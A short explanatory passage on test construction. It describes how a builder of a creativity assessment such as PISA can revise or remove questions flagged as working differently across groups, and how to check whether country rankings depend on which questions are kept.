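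**The builder revises or removes the flagged questions.** A flag shows that a question works differently for two groups, but not why, so the reviewers should look at it again with real answers from both. If they can identify a cause, such as an unfamiliar building or a scoring guide that favors one group, the builder can change that, and then needs another trial to find out whether the change worked.

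Removing every flagged question would be simpler, but it can leave a test that measures a much narrower kind of creativity. In PISA, it would have left five of the 30 questions, most of them about drawing or science. A builder could instead remove the few questions with large gaps, then calculate each country's average with and without the remaining flagged questions. If two countries change places in the ranking, the difference between them depends on the choice of questions, and the builder shouldn't report it as a difference in creativity.
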